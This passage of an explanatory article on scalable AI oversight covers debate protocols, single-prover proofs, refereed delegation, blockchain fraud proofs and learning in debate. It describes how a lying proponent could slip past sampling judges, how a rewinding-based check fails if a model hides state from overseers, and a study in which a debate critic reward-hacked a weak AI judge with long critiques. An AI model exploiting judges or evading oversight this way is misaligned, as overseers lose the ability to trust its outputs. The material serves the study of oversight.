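Which judge does less work depends on the shape of the computation. Bisection needs about three thousand symbols for the fifty-cell binary counter, while a circuit with one layer for each of its steps would have over 10<sup>15</sup> layers. But suppose a circuit has a million input bits and a trillion gates in 100 equal layers. To bisect it, the judge would have to read about seven layers of ten billion bits each. With the 2008 proof, the judge reads the input and does a modest amount of work for each of the 100 layers.

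### Why human judgement blocks these proofs

All these proofs require a complete description of the computation that the parties can rewrite as polynomials. A fully formalised mathematical claim needs neither a challenger nor random questions, because a proof checker reads every step. For example, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a 17-million-line Lean proof of the hypothesis as correct in November 2026.

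Human judgement has no such description. Suppose four studies have the labels (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the oracle O says whether people find a clear flaw in each. If O takes the place of g in the sum-check example, the judge has to find its value at (5, 3) in the last step, but there is no such study to show to anyone. One can define a value there by drawing a suitable polynomial through the four real answers, which gives

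8 · O(0, 0) − 12 · O(0, 1) − 10 · O(1, 0) + 15 · O(1, 1).

Calculating this takes all four answers. With a million studies, it would generally take all million answers, so the judge might as well carry out the whole plan.

A result relativises if it remains true when all parties get access to the same oracle. The equality of open debate and PSPACE relativises, because the judge only queries the oracle about moves the debaters actually make. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, because a 1994 result shows that it fails with probability 1 if the oracle's answers are random. Chen and colleagues quote the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team as saying that a proof result "must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety.

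No single-prover protocol can avoid this in general. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) prove in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that, with a random oracle, some t-step computations require the judge to make a number of queries proportional to t. This holds even if the judge and proponent can exchange many messages, and even if the judge needs protection only against proponents who make a limited number of queries.

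One false answer flips the exclusive-or of a thousand answers, but without a challenger, a judge who checks ten of them at random finds it only 1% of the time. A challenger who knows which answer is false can name it.

### Checking a sample of the answers

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen and colleagues get around this impossibility by restricting the computation or the oracle. They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. If a wrong answer changes which questions are asked later, the answers to those questions still count as correct if they match what people would say.

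A false claim about a robust computation must then depend on many false answers. If the computation tolerates 1% errors, a proponent defending a false result needs more than 1% of the answers to be false, and 200 random checks miss all of them with probability at most 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 13%. 200 checks give the same bound whether the computation asks people a hundred thousand questions or a billion.

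The judge must also check that the list of answers would produce the claimed result, without reading the whole list. When no question depends on an earlier answer, the protocol works as follows.

1. The parties run an interactive proof of proximity, in which the judge reads only a few places in a long list but will usually detect a list that is far from any list leading to the claimed result.
2. The proponent supplies the questions and answers at those places, and the judge puts the same questions to people.
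3. The proponent uses the 2008 proof to show that these are the questions the computation really asks.

The input fixes the true list, so the proponent cannot change it to suit the places the judge checks. When later questions depend on earlier answers, small changes at one level could lead to many different lists at the next, and the proponent could choose among them after seeing where the judge looks. To prevent this, the proponent first sends a checksum for each level, a short summary that differs between any two lists that are close to the same list.

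Chen and colleagues prove four theorems. In the table, the computation is a circuit of depth D with an n-bit input and ℓ questions to the oracle. Where questions depend on earlier answers, they form d levels. The table omits logarithmic factors and factors that depend on question length and security level.

| Condition | Judge's time | Oracle queries | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-robust, all questions fixed by the input | εℓD + 1/ε + n | 1/ε | D |
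| ε-robust, questions in d levels | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | d/ε | dD |
| ε-robust, with cryptography | 1/ε + n | 1/ε | constant |
| Low-degree oracle, with cryptography | n | 1 | log n |

The first two theorems hold against proponents with unlimited computing time. Their judge needs fewer human answers but may still need a lot of computer time. With a billion questions, depth 100 and ε = 1%, εℓD is a billion. That is a small amount of work if a program does this part of the judge's job and people answer only the sampled questions.

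The third theorem removes the term εℓD. The proponent hashes its whole list into a short fingerprint, which fixes the list, and proves that the list leads to the claimed result. The judge then opens a few random entries. The protocol protects only against proponents who cannot break the cryptography.

The fourth theorem drops robustness and instead requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial. The proponent commits to one polynomial that passes through all the questions and another that passes through all the answers. The judge evaluates both at a random point and queries the oracle once to check that its answer to the first value equals the second. As in sum-check, if any of the proponent's answers is false, this check fails at nearly every point.

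### Rewinding the model and signing the answers

Guan and colleagues reduce the judge's work without cryptography by relying on the overseers' control of the computer that runs the AI model. The proponent works out its list but does not send it. Each time the judge wants to see an entry, it restores the model to its state just after finishing the list, so the answer cannot depend on the judge's other questions. Questioning separate copies of a debater has a similar effect. After reading the circuit once, the judge needs only about n + 1/ε time, plus the length of the output, and O(1/ε) oracle queries. The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere that the judge does not reset.

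They tested the protocol on images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a program that guessed a digit from six visible pixels, and the computation took a majority vote over many random sets of pixels from the same image. For votes of 256 to 67 million guesses, the judge needed a median of about 76 oracle queries. At the largest size, the judge took about an eighth of the time needed to run the computation directly, while the proponent took about 60 times as long.

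The test shows that the protocol runs as designed, but the task suits it unusually well. The permitted chance of error was 2<sup>−40</sup>, and 76 random checks achieve that only if a false result requires about 30% of the answers to be false. If a false result required only 1% of them to be false, the same security would take nearly 2,800 checks.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) replaces robustness with trust in whoever answers the questions. Each answer carries a digital signature, so the proponent can prove that all the answers it used are genuine, even in a fragile computation. The judge doesn't have to ask the questions again. But if people act as the oracle, they have to answer every question in the computation and sign each answer, whereas in the other protocols the proponent can predict most of the answers.

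### Does human judgement meet either condition?

Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural requirement because people make mistakes, so a result that depends on a few human answers doesn't mean much. They suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority. They leave open how to formalise this and which real tasks would qualify.

Such repetition protects against random mistakes, but not against a proponent who chooses where to lie. Suppose a plan accepts only if all of 1,000 answers are yes. One false answer, or 0.1% of the total, can overturn the result. If nine people answer each question and the majority decides, the proponent can overturn the result by putting five false answers on the same question. Those five are only about 0.06% of the 9,000 answers, so repetition has lowered the share of false answers the plan can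 tolerate.

Robustness also depends on the input. A majority vote over 99 papers tolerates 16 wrong answers if 66 papers support the conclusion, but none if exactly 50 do. The theorems in *How to Avoid Debate* require the computation to be robust on every input of a given length. Guan and colleagues require it to be robust only on the given input. This condition is much easier to satisfy, but the judge still has to know that it holds. If 49 papers support the conclusion and the proponent reports 50, a few random checks will probably miss the lie, so a judge who wrongly believes the computation is robust can accept a false claim.

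Both papers also treat the oracle as a fixed function with one right answer to each question, and the judge rejects the claim if any sampled answer is wrong. If a model predicts human answers correctly 99% of the time, an honest proponent using it will fail at least one of 200 random checks about 87% of the time. A judge could allow a few mismatches when the computation tolerates many more errors than the proponent makes, but the published theorems do not cover this. They also do not cover questions on which people disagree, which doubly-efficient debate handles by having the proponent state probabilities.

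The low-degree condition fits databases better than people. Any database has a low-degree polynomial that agrees with all its entries, but someone the judge trusts has to calculate the polynomial's values between those entries. For human judgement, those values are answers to questions nobody can answer, like the one about study (5, 3). Chen and colleagues hope to extend the result to oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. A judge who used such a model in place of people would have a description to work with, but a proponent could then win by exploiting the model's mistakes.

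### The debate side's reply

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* replies that its condition, a limit on fractional block sensitivity, already includes robustness for any fixed rule that combines answers. If a conclusion survives a share ε of wrong answers, checking every answer with equal probability is enough to bound this measure by 1/ε. A challenger can often do better with unequal probabilities. In the earlier example with 17 false answers among 66 supporting papers, checking one paper at random from all 99 finds a false answer about 17% of the time, while choosing only from the 66 finds one about 26% of the time. The difference is much larger when a conclusion depends on a single record among thousands, because equal-probability sampling would almost never pick it.

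The best sampling probabilities depend only on the form of the argument and the proponent's stated answers, so if those probabilities are easy to calculate, a program on the judge's side could do the sampling. For arguments that tolerate errors, the two approaches are therefore closer than the title *How to Avoid Debate* suggests. Computations that don't tolerate errors, such as the exclusive-or of a thousand answers, still need a challenger who knows where the error is.

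*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* nevertheless calls the two frameworks incomparable because they have different starting points. The single-prover protocols need an explicit circuit that everyone agrees on in advance and that the proponent evaluates in full. In the debate, the proponent builds the argument as it goes along and expands only the disputed parts. In the earlier example with five splits, the circuit would contain all of the roughly 9.5 billion final questions, while an honest debater who can answer each part directly needs only 495 answers. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem how a single prover could convince a judge who has no description of the computation. People training an AI system to do something they cannot do themselves are usually in that judge's position.

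## Bisection in outsourced computing and blockchains: whether an honest challenger is there

Single-prover proofs don't need an honest challenger, but systems that use bisection do. Cryptographers proposed bisection in 2011 as a way to check rented computing power, and blockchains that hold billions of dollars now use it to settle disputes. Each of these systems needs at least one honest party that can redo the computation and object in time.

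### A client with several servers

Suppose a client pays two companies to run the same long program. If they return the same output, the client accepts it. If the outputs differ, the client has to find out which one is wrong without running the program itself. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum call this refereed delegation. In *Refereed Delegation of Computation* they show that the client can get the right output if even one of the companies it hires is honest, whereas a majority vote fails when most of them lie.

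The client acts as the judge and asks both servers for the configuration halfway through the run. If the two configurations match, the servers agree on how the second half starts and disagree on how it ends, so the error lies there. If they differ, the error lies in the first half. The client keeps halving until the servers agree on the configuration before a single step and disagree on the one after it, and then runs that step itself.

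In the eight-step run from 3, an honest server reports the output 3 and a lying one reports 5. If the liar states 10 for step 4, 15 for step 2 and 14 for step 3, only the first differs from the honest server's answers. The client then computes the step from 14 itself, gets 12 rather than 10, and rejects the output 5. Neither server had to choose a half, so an honest server only has to run the program and report the results.

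However, if all the servers return the same wrong output, no dispute ever starts.

### Replacing whole memories with fingerprints

A computer's memory can fill many gigabytes, so the servers send hashes of it instead. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, typically 32 bytes. It is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, applies such a function in layers.

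1. Each server divides its memory into blocks and hashes each block.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results, until a single hash remains. This is the root.
3. During the bisection it sends only the root, along with the machine's state and the position of its head.
4. When one step remains, a server reveals the block under the head and the hashes that connect it to the root. If there are eight blocks and the head is over block 3, these are the hash of block 4, the joint hash of blocks 1 and 2, and the joint hash of blocks 5 to 8.
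5. The judge rebuilds the root from these pieces and checks that it matches the root both servers gave for that moment.
6. The judge carries out the step, puts the new contents in place of block 3, and rebuilds the root with the same three hashes. A server that gave a different root for the next moment was wrong.

Two servers disputing a program that fills a trillion cells in a trillion steps send roots instead of whole configurations. With 32-byte hashes, the roots take up about 2,600 bytes over 40 rounds, and the last step needs about 1,300 more.

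This saving depends on the assumption that the server cannot find two memories with the same root. Ordinary bisection doesn't need that assumption and is safe even against opponents with unlimited computing time. A server that found such a pair could agree to the shared root during the halving and later reveal whichever memory supported its output. The judge would see two valid sets of hashes and could not tell which memory was real. For a good 32-byte hash, finding such a pair by brute force takes about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts.

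Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, built a prototype called Quin that applies the protocol to ordinary Windows programs on x86 processors. They tested it with several settings on live cloud servers and judged it practical for both the servers and the client.

### Fewer rounds without hashing

Forty rounds are slow if each message takes hours to arrive. *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) gives another protocol that needs only one round and is safe against servers with unlimited computing time. It works for circuits whose wiring a program can describe using very little memory.

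Kol and Raz independently found the same one-round result and extended it to a trade-off between rounds and communication. For a circuit of depth d, a protocol with r rounds exchanges about d<sup>1/r</sup> bits, times a factor polylogarithmic in the circuit's size. Ignoring that factor, a circuit a million gates deep requires a million bits in one round, 1,000 in two and 100 in three. The single-prover proof of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum needs about as many rounds as the circuit has layers, so adding a second prover greatly reduces the number of rounds.

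These protocols rewrite the circuit as polynomials, so they have the same difficulty with human judgement as single-prover proofs. They also require the judge to question each server in private. A blockchain publishes every message, which is one reason blockchains use bisection with hashes.

### Blockchains that accept a result unless someone objects

Ethereum is a public ledger kept by many computers that all repeat every transaction, which makes computing on it expensive. A rollup carries out transactions elsewhere and posts their data and results to Ethereum. In an optimistic rollup, a result stands unless someone disputes it within a set time. A program on Ethereum then acts as the judge, enforcing the rules and executing the last disputed instruction. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) traces this design from refereed delegation to Truebit, an early system for checking computations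 on a blockchain, and then to the rollups Arbitrum and Optimism.

On Arbitrum One, a proponent posts a new result about once an hour. A challenger disputes it by posting a different one. Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD* describes the current dispute protocol. The parties first bisect the sequence of blocks, which are batches of transactions, to find the first block they disagree on. They then bisect the work within that block until they reach a range of 2<sup>23</sup> (about 8.4 million) instructions, and bisect that range down to one instruction. A dispute can cover up to 2<sup>69</sup> steps.

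Optimism's main chain has had a similar game since June 2024, according to The Block's *OP Mainnet implements 'fault proofs' to strengthen rollup decentralization* (2024). The game has 73 levels: the first 30 narrow the dispute to one block, and the other 43 narrow it to one instruction. The table uses the default settings in Optimism's *Fault proofs reference*, but individual chains can change them. ETH is Ethereum's currency.

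| | Arbitrum One | Optimism's defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit to post a result | 3,600 ETH | set by each chain |
| Deposits during a dispute | 555 ETH and 79 ETH at the two finer levels | from 0.08 ETH for the first move to 60 ETH for the last |
| Time limits | 6.4 days to object, 6.4 to settle the dispute, and a two-day grace period | 3.5 days of thinking time for each side, and 3.5 days before the verdict is final |
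| Who receives a liar's deposit | 1% to defenders, the rest to the chain's owners | whoever refuted the claim |

The size of Arbitrum's main deposit, 3,600 ETH, reflects the harm a dispute can do by preventing anyone from completing a withdrawal to Ethereum while it runs. Arbitrum calculates that users had about $3.4 billion on the chain in October 2024, so a week's delay would cost them about $3.27 million at 5% interest. The deposit was worth about $9.2 million at the exchange rate used in that calculation.

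None of these documents gives the number of disputes so far or their outcomes. Some disputes have taken place, since Arbitrum's overview links to a tool that replays real bisections from the chain. A record of few disputes would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the deposits deter liars or that nobody has tried a serious attack.

### Delay by many false claimants

The protocol for two servers is vulnerable when anyone can join under any number of names. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes an attacker who posts the correct result, defends it in a dispute and loses on purpose. The protocol of Canetti and colleagues, in the post's words, "doesn't reveal lies, it reveals liars". Honest parties therefore cannot rely on others who make the same claim to defend it, and each has to fight its own disputes.

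Arbitrum's previous protocol made a defender face its challengers one after another. An attacker willing to forfeit deposits could keep opening disputes and, in theory, delay a verdict indefinitely, as The Block's *Offchain Labs releases Arbitrum BoLD on mainnet for permissionless validation* explains. If each dispute took a week, 52 false challengers could hold up withdrawals for a year.

BoLD ties each claim to a history of the computation instead of to a person. Whoever posts a result also posts the root of a hash tree over the states that led to it, and every later move must be consistent with that root. In the small example, a defender of the true run would commit to 3, 7, 15, 14, 12 and so on. That defender could not then state 11 at step 4, because no set of hashes would connect 11 to the root. Someone who wants to lose on purpose has to commit to a false history, which counts as a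 separate claim. Because there is only one true history, honest strangers always make compatible moves, and another can continue if one goes offline.

The disputes also run at the same time, and each claim has a clock that runs while the claim is unanswered. A claim wins when its clock reaches the limit. If an honest party answers every rival promptly, the true claim's clock runs almost without interruption, however many rivals there are, so the dispute ends after about one challenge period.

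Cartesi, another rollup developer, has rival claims play a knockout tournament. Twice as many false claims add only one more round to it.

### How much money and equipment honesty takes

These protocols bound the delay, but the honest side still has to answer every false claim, and making a false claim takes less work than refuting one. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing challenge bonds in Arbitrum BoLD* therefore limits the guarantee to cases where at least one honest party has not run out of resources. Arbitrum chose its deposits so that an attacker has to spend $6.46 for every dollar the defenders spend, even when transaction fees are very high. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 would be safer, but opening a dispute would then require a deposit of about a million ETH.

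Optimism's defenders have no such advantage. A dispute that goes to the last level requires about 691 ETH in deposits, split almost evenly between the sides. Optimism warns that honest challengers together need more money than the attacker, because otherwise the attacker can post claims until the challengers can no longer afford to respond. If that happens, a guardian with special powers can give the attacker's deposits to the honest side. This threat may well deter attackers, but users then depend on the guardian as well as the game.

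The two projects also disagree about how large deposits should be. OP Labs' *Incentivizing honesty and participation in the OP Stack’s Fault Proof System* argues for keeping them as small as possible so that more honest people can afford to take part. Arbitrum favors large deposits to discourage attacks, and lets strangers pool their money through a program that holds it for them.

Even with enough money, an honest challenger may be unable to recompute an old result, because it needs the original transaction data, which Ethereum keeps for only about 18 days. If an Optimism challenger has no archive of this data and reaches the lower half of a dispute over an older block, it will probably lose unless it finds a copy before its 3.5 days run out. This should not happen as long as valid results come in regularly, since each one becomes the starting point for the next dispute.

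An honest challenger cannot win if the program that resolves disputes is out of date or does not support the chain. L2BEAT, a site that assesses rollups, describes one chain whose dispute program predates the chain's latest upgrade. The program cannot process current blocks, so it cannot resolve any dispute correctly. On another chain that L2BEAT lists, the program crashes because its built-in list of chains omits that one.

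Even working programs need repairs. *Vulnerability in Kona fallback proof system*, a notice on Optimism's governance forum, reports that auditors found flaws in a backup program in January 2026. Its designers assume such bugs exist, so they keep other safeguards, including the power to cancel individual disputes. In April, Optimism announced a security fix in *op-challenger* that all users of the standard challenger software had to install.

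A challenger also needs permission to play. New chains built with Optimism's standard tool start with a version of the game that only a designated proponent and a designated challenger can play. Arbitrum One and Optimism's main chain have opened their games to everyone. L2BEAT considers Optimism's main chain mature enough that users could withdraw their money even if its operators turned malicious and its Security Council, which can intervene in emergencies, disappeared.

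Finally, the challenger's messages have to reach the judge. Arbitrum allows about a week for objections because its designers think this is the longest an attacker could block messages on Ethereum before people intervened. The same problem arises when the judge is a simple wallet on a phone. *Proofs of Proof-of-Stake with Sublinear Complexity* (Agrawal, Neu and colleagues, 2022) uses bisection over hash trees to let such a wallet find out the current state of Ethereum from several untrusted computers. For ten years of history, this takes 180 times less communication than the best earlier design. But the method assumes that the wallet can reach at least one honest computer. An attacker who controls all of the wallet's connections can prevent this, so Agrawal, Neu and colleagues say the method is not always suitable.

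### Why a challenger may stop checking

If nobody ever posts a false result, checking is a waste of money, so challengers are tempted to stop. Once they stop, posting a false result becomes profitable. This problem is called the verifier's dilemma.

A simple game with one proponent and one challenger shows how it works. Let c be the cost of checking a result and R the reward for catching a false one. Let G be what the proponent gains from a false result that nobody checks, and D the deposit it loses if the challenger does check. Suppose R is greater than c. Neither side can settle on one fixed choice, because the other side's best reply would make that choice a mistake. In equilibrium, both choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent:

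- the proponent posts a false result with probability c/R;
- the challenger checks with probability G/(G + D).

If checking costs $10 and catching a false result pays $100,000, one result in 10,000 is false. If a successful lie is worth $90 million and the deposit is $10 million, the challenger checks 90% of results. Raising the deposit to $90 million leaves lies just as common in this game, but the challenger then checks only 50% of results, so half of the lies succeed instead of a tenth. Lies become rarer if checking costs less or catching a false result pays more.

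Real challengers have other reasons to check. Many own assets on the chain and would lose money if a false result were accepted. Every Arbitrum computer that follows the chain also checks results as part of its normal work, which keeps c low. But when many people could check, each may leave it to the others.

Arbitrum cites research by its developers that found the same pattern in a more detailed model. Without a payment for checking, the only equilibrium is mixed, but if honest parties are paid to check, there is an equilibrium in which everyone's behaviour is fixed. Future versions of Arbitrum may include "attention challenges", which would reward people for showing that they had checked a result, whether or not it was correct.

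For now, most of the money goes to posting results rather than defending them. Arbitrum proposes to pay whoever is currently posting results 3% to 4% a year on the deposit, or 108 to 144 ETH. Defenders share 1% of what a liar forfeits and get their transaction fees back. Their share is small because paying them the whole deposit would lead honest parties to waste effort racing one another to make each move.

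Optimism's rules give the deposit to whoever refutes the false claim. Base, a chain, uses the same formula for deposits. Its rules, *Bond Incentives*, acknowledge that nothing explicitly covers the cost of running a challenger and assume that deposits won in disputes are enough. A challenger can win a deposit only when somebody lies, so challengers earn less as the system gets better at deterring lies.

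Rollups can depend less on challengers because the computation being checked is precisely specified. Base also has contracts that accept a result with either a cryptographic proof or a proof from secure hardware, and let people challenge proofs that turn out to be invalid.

### When two honest computers disagree

Arun and colleagues adapted refereed delegation to machine learning, where a client might pay two companies to train the same language model. They avoid cryptographic proofs because producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. Their protocol, Verde, finds the disputed step in two phases.

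The first phase finds the training step where the two runs diverge. Hashing a model with eight billion parameters takes about 15 seconds, so the companies do not hash it after every step. They save N checkpoints during training and send all of their hashes at once. The judge finds the first hash that differs, and the companies rerun only the stretch of training before that checkpoint, saving N checkpoints within it. With N = 20, the rerunning adds less than 6% to the work of training. With N = 100, it adds about 1%, but the checkpoints take up several terabytes.

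In the second phase, the companies send a hash for each operation in that training step, such as a matrix multiplication, and the judge finds the first hash where they differ. If the companies disagree about which operation comes next, the judge consults the model's specification. If they disagree about an operation's inputs, the hashes show where those inputs came from. The judge has to run the operation only if they agree on the inputs and disagree on the result, and this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

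The protocol assumes that two honest companies get identical results, but with ordinary software they often don't. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the next number the format can represent is 100,000,008. So (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1. Different graphics processors add numbers in different orders, so two honest companies could report different hashes, and one of them would lose the dispute as if it had lied.

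Verde's solution is a software library called RepOps, which makes every processor add in the same order. RepOps made training a Llama model with one billion parameters take 67% longer on a powerful processor and 374% longer on an older one with less memory. So far it handles only one number format and one processor per company, while developers train large models on many processors at once.

Arun and colleagues compare this with an earlier method in which the companies calculate at higher precision, round the results and record any rounding decisions that could have gone up or down. That method slows training less, but it produced 18 megabytes of records per training step for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and it assumes that differences between processors never exceed the extra precision.

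Verde depends on at least one company being honest. If they all lie in different ways, the protocol exposes every liar but one and accepts the last one's output. Arun and colleagues therefore want a large market of companies that are unlikely to collude or to suffer the same fault, such as a failure in a shared data centre. They also want payment for the work of settling disputes.

### Choosing between two models with one experiment

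In Verde, the parties dispute whether a company trained a model as agreed. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, ask which of two finished models is more accurate when finding the truth about even one case is expensive. Their example is a researcher comparing two models that predict how proteins interact. To test a prediction, the researcher has to make the proteins and examine them under an electron microscope.

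To compare the models' error rates to within about one percentage point, the researcher would normally need on the order of 10,000 such experiments. With two provers, at least one of them honest, a single experiment is enough:

1. The researcher draws the 10,000 cases at random and sends them to both provers.
2. Each prover reports the true answer and both models' predictions for every case.
3. If the two reports differ anywhere, the researcher picks one difference and checks it, with an experiment if necessary.
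4. The researcher then relies on the report of the prover who was right about that case.

An honest prover is never wrong, so one false answer discredits all the prover's other answers. Similarly, in bisection, one bad step decides the whole dispute.

The problem is harder when both models are very accurate. If they differ on only one case in a billion, 10,000 random cases almost certainly won't show which is better. The researcher then needs samples from the cases where the models disagree, and *Refereed Learning* shows how the provers can supply these in a way that lets the researcher verify they are fairly drawn. For models that give right-or-wrong answers on equally likely cases, the researcher still needs only one experiment to choose a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one, for any chosen ε above 0. With only one prover, the researcher would have to test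 almost every possible case.

However, the honest prover may need exponential time for this. The paper proves that no protocol can avoid that exponential time in general if the provers can only query the models. It also proves that a protocol that avoided it for models with known code would solve problems that most researchers believe take exponential time. As with debates about PSPACE, a prover with realistic resources therefore cannot rely on the guarantee unless it already has useful information about the models.

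### Human judgement in place of an instruction

A blockchain's judge can always rule correctly on the last step, because one instruction has exactly one correct result. BoLD relies on this to let strangers defend the same history. If some steps are human judgements, two honest AI systems may write different histories, just as two graphics processors do. For example, one system might predict that people would find a clear flaw in a study while the other predicts that they would not, and each could have good reasons.

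RepOps removes such differences by prescribing the order of every addition. Nobody can remove differences between people's opinions this way. Doubly-efficient debate instead allows a margin of error, which a dishonest proponent can exploit. The rule in *Refereed Learning* has a related weakness with human judgement, because it treats an honest prover as the liar if that prover mispredicts the one answer the researcher checks.

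AI debate also needs independent parties. In outsourced computing, a client can hire rival companies, and on an open blockchain anyone who doubts a result can check it. The two sides in an AI debate, however, are often copies of one model, so they may not be independent, like two companies in the same data centre.

Other problems of blockchains hardly arise in AI oversight. The overseers decide how many models take part, so an attacker cannot bring in a crowd of false claimants. They can also make sure that each side has the data and computing time it needs and that its messages arrive. The verifier's dilemma remains, since running a challenger that rarely finds anything costs money, and overseers may be tempted to run it less often. They could adapt attention challenges by mixing known false claims in with the real ones to test whether the challenger is still checking.

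If a blockchain dispute ends wrongly, anyone with a suitable computer can also rerun the computation and show that the verdict is false, and a guardian or Security Council can then step in. This protection may be missing when AI systems are more capable than their overseers, since overseers who hold a debate because they cannot work out the answer themselves cannot check the verdict this way.

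## Whether training finds the winning strategy, and what happens when the judge errs

Debate theorems prove that the side defending the true claim can win, in some cases with limited computing time. They do not prove that training will produce a model that plays the winning strategy. Training also rewards whichever answer the judge rules for, so wrong verdicts can teach the debaters to give wrong answers. Both problems arise even when the challenger is capable and tries to win.

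### Learning the judge's rule from verdicts

Most proofs about debate assume that the debaters know the rule the judge uses to pick a winner. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They argue that AI systems may surpass people less through computing power than through what they have learned about the world, so a theory of oversight should treat debaters as learners. In their model, the debaters know only a set of rules the judge might be using and have to infer the right one from the judge's verdicts.

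The set-up is a form of online learning, in which a learner answers one question after another and we count its mistakes.

1. A question arrives.
2. The proponent answers yes or no.
3. The two debaters exchange a fixed number of arguments.
4. The judge gives a verdict, yes or no, that depends on the question and the arguments.
5. The next question arrives, and the debaters never learn the true answer to the last one.

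The true answer is the one a proponent could get the judge to reach no matter how the challenger replied. A verdict can differ from it if someone argues badly, for example if a list contains a repeated number but the challenger names the wrong two positions. So the debaters learn from a verdict only which side won with one set of arguments, whereas in ordinary online learning the learner sees the true answer every time.

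Lechner and colleagues use the debate learning dimension to measure how hard a set of possible rules is to learn. It is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force the debaters to make. The adversary chooses the questions and makes up the verdicts along the way, but at least one possible rule must fit all the verdicts. At the end, the adversary picks the fitting rule that makes the largest number of the debaters' past answers wrong. Debaters who cooperate and do not randomise can learn with a bounded number of mistakes exactly when the dimension is finite, and the dimension is then the best possible bound.

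The bound counts only mistakes, not computing time. The strategy that achieves the bound considers every possible future course of the debates at each step, which no system could do for arguments in natural language. A small dimension therefore doesn't show that practical training would succeed.

### Opposing debaters who fail to learn

A proponent can keep winning with a false answer if its challenger is too passive. Suppose the proponent faces the same yes-or-no question repeatedly and has two possible arguments. The decisive argument makes the judge reach the true answer, whatever the challenger replies. If the proponent uses the weak argument, the judge follows the challenger. The proponent does not know which argument is which, so it starts with a random answer and argument, and changes them only when it loses.

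If the challenger gives in whenever it can, a proponent who starts with the false answer and the weak argument never loses and never changes them. The proponent starts this way one time in four, so 1,000 debates produce at least 250 mistakes on average. If the challenger always objects, the proponent loses one and a half debates on average before it finds the true answer and the decisive argument.

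Challengers are usually measured by the number of debates they lose in the worst case. This does not distinguish one challenger from another, because in the worst case the proponent always has a decisive argument and every challenger loses every debate. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose counting only the losses that the challenger could have avoided, which they call its regret. The number of wrong answers is then at most the proponent's losses plus the challenger's regret, because whenever the proponent's answer is wrong, either the proponent loses or the challenger loses a debate it could have won.

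Even debaters who minimise regret may fail to learn something that cooperating debaters learn at once. In a second example, the judge always gives the true answer to one special question, whatever the debaters argue. There are also infinitely many routine questions, to which everyone knows the answer is no. To defend that answer, the proponent must guess which of two arguments is decisive, and the right guess varies from question to question.

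Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, because the first verdict on the special question reveals its answer. When the debaters oppose each other, the proponent cannot guarantee losing fewer than half its debates, because it can only guess on the routine questions. But a proponent that ignores the verdicts and answers the special question at random every time also loses no more than half, so it is optimal by this measure. If the special question comes up 1,000 times in a row, this proponent makes about 500 mistakes.

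The example shows that a worst-case guarantee can be too weak to require learning. This is a weaker result than the paper's introduction suggests when it presents the example as a case where opposing debaters cannot learn. A proponent who remembered the first verdict on the special question would satisfy the same worst-case limit, make at most one mistake on that question and win more debates, so training that rewards wins would favour such a proponent.

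Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore training with cooperating agents. However, their cooperating debaters share the goal of minimising mistakes. Debate sets models against each other because overseers cannot take that shared goal for granted.

### Reaching equilibrium when the payoffs are fixed

Earlier work on learning to debate treats debate as a repeated game with fixed payoffs and looks for fast ways to reach an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The main obstacle is the number of possible moves. There are 2<sup>1000</sup> possible 1,000-bit messages, too many for a player to keep a score for each.

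*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) assumes that each player has a best-reply oracle, which finds the move that would have done best against the opponent's play so far and does not involve human judgement. A player's regret is how much less it earned than it would have by always playing the best single move. Using the oracle alone does not guarantee low regret, but adding random noise to the payoffs before each search does. Over T rounds with N possible moves, regret is then at most a constant times √(T ln N). For 1,000-bit messages and a million rounds, with a win worth 1 and a constant of 1, this bound is about 0.026 per round. When both players in a zero-sum game keep their regret this low, their average play approaches an equilibrium.

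Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025), in *The Hidden Game Problem*, use the fact that most possible messages are useless as arguments. They assume that r of the N moves earn more than all the others whatever the opponent does, but that the players do not know which. Their algorithm keeps a short list of moves and repeatedly adds those that would have done best so far. These are always among the r good moves, so the list stays short, and the computing time per round does not depend on N. The algorithm also keeps regret low by a stricter measure, which includes what a player could have gained by consistently swapping one move for another. With ten good moves and a million rounds, this regret is about 0.05 per round, again with the constant set to 1.

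Both results assume that finding the best reply takes a single step. In the debate about RSA-2048, the challenger's best reply is to pick the range that contains a factor, but the challenger cannot find that range. The condition in *The Hidden Game Problem* is also more plausible for separating sense from nonsense than for choosing among sensible arguments, because whether a sensible argument wins often depends on the reply. Lechner and colleagues point out that players with fixed payoffs never have to learn the judge's rule. Both papers also assume that the equilibrium answer is true.

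In practice, models learn the judge's rule, including its flaws. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to debate before a weaker AI judge. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) The judge favoured long critiques, so in early runs the critic learned to win almost every time by writing them. Training worked only after the researchers limited critiques to 150 words.

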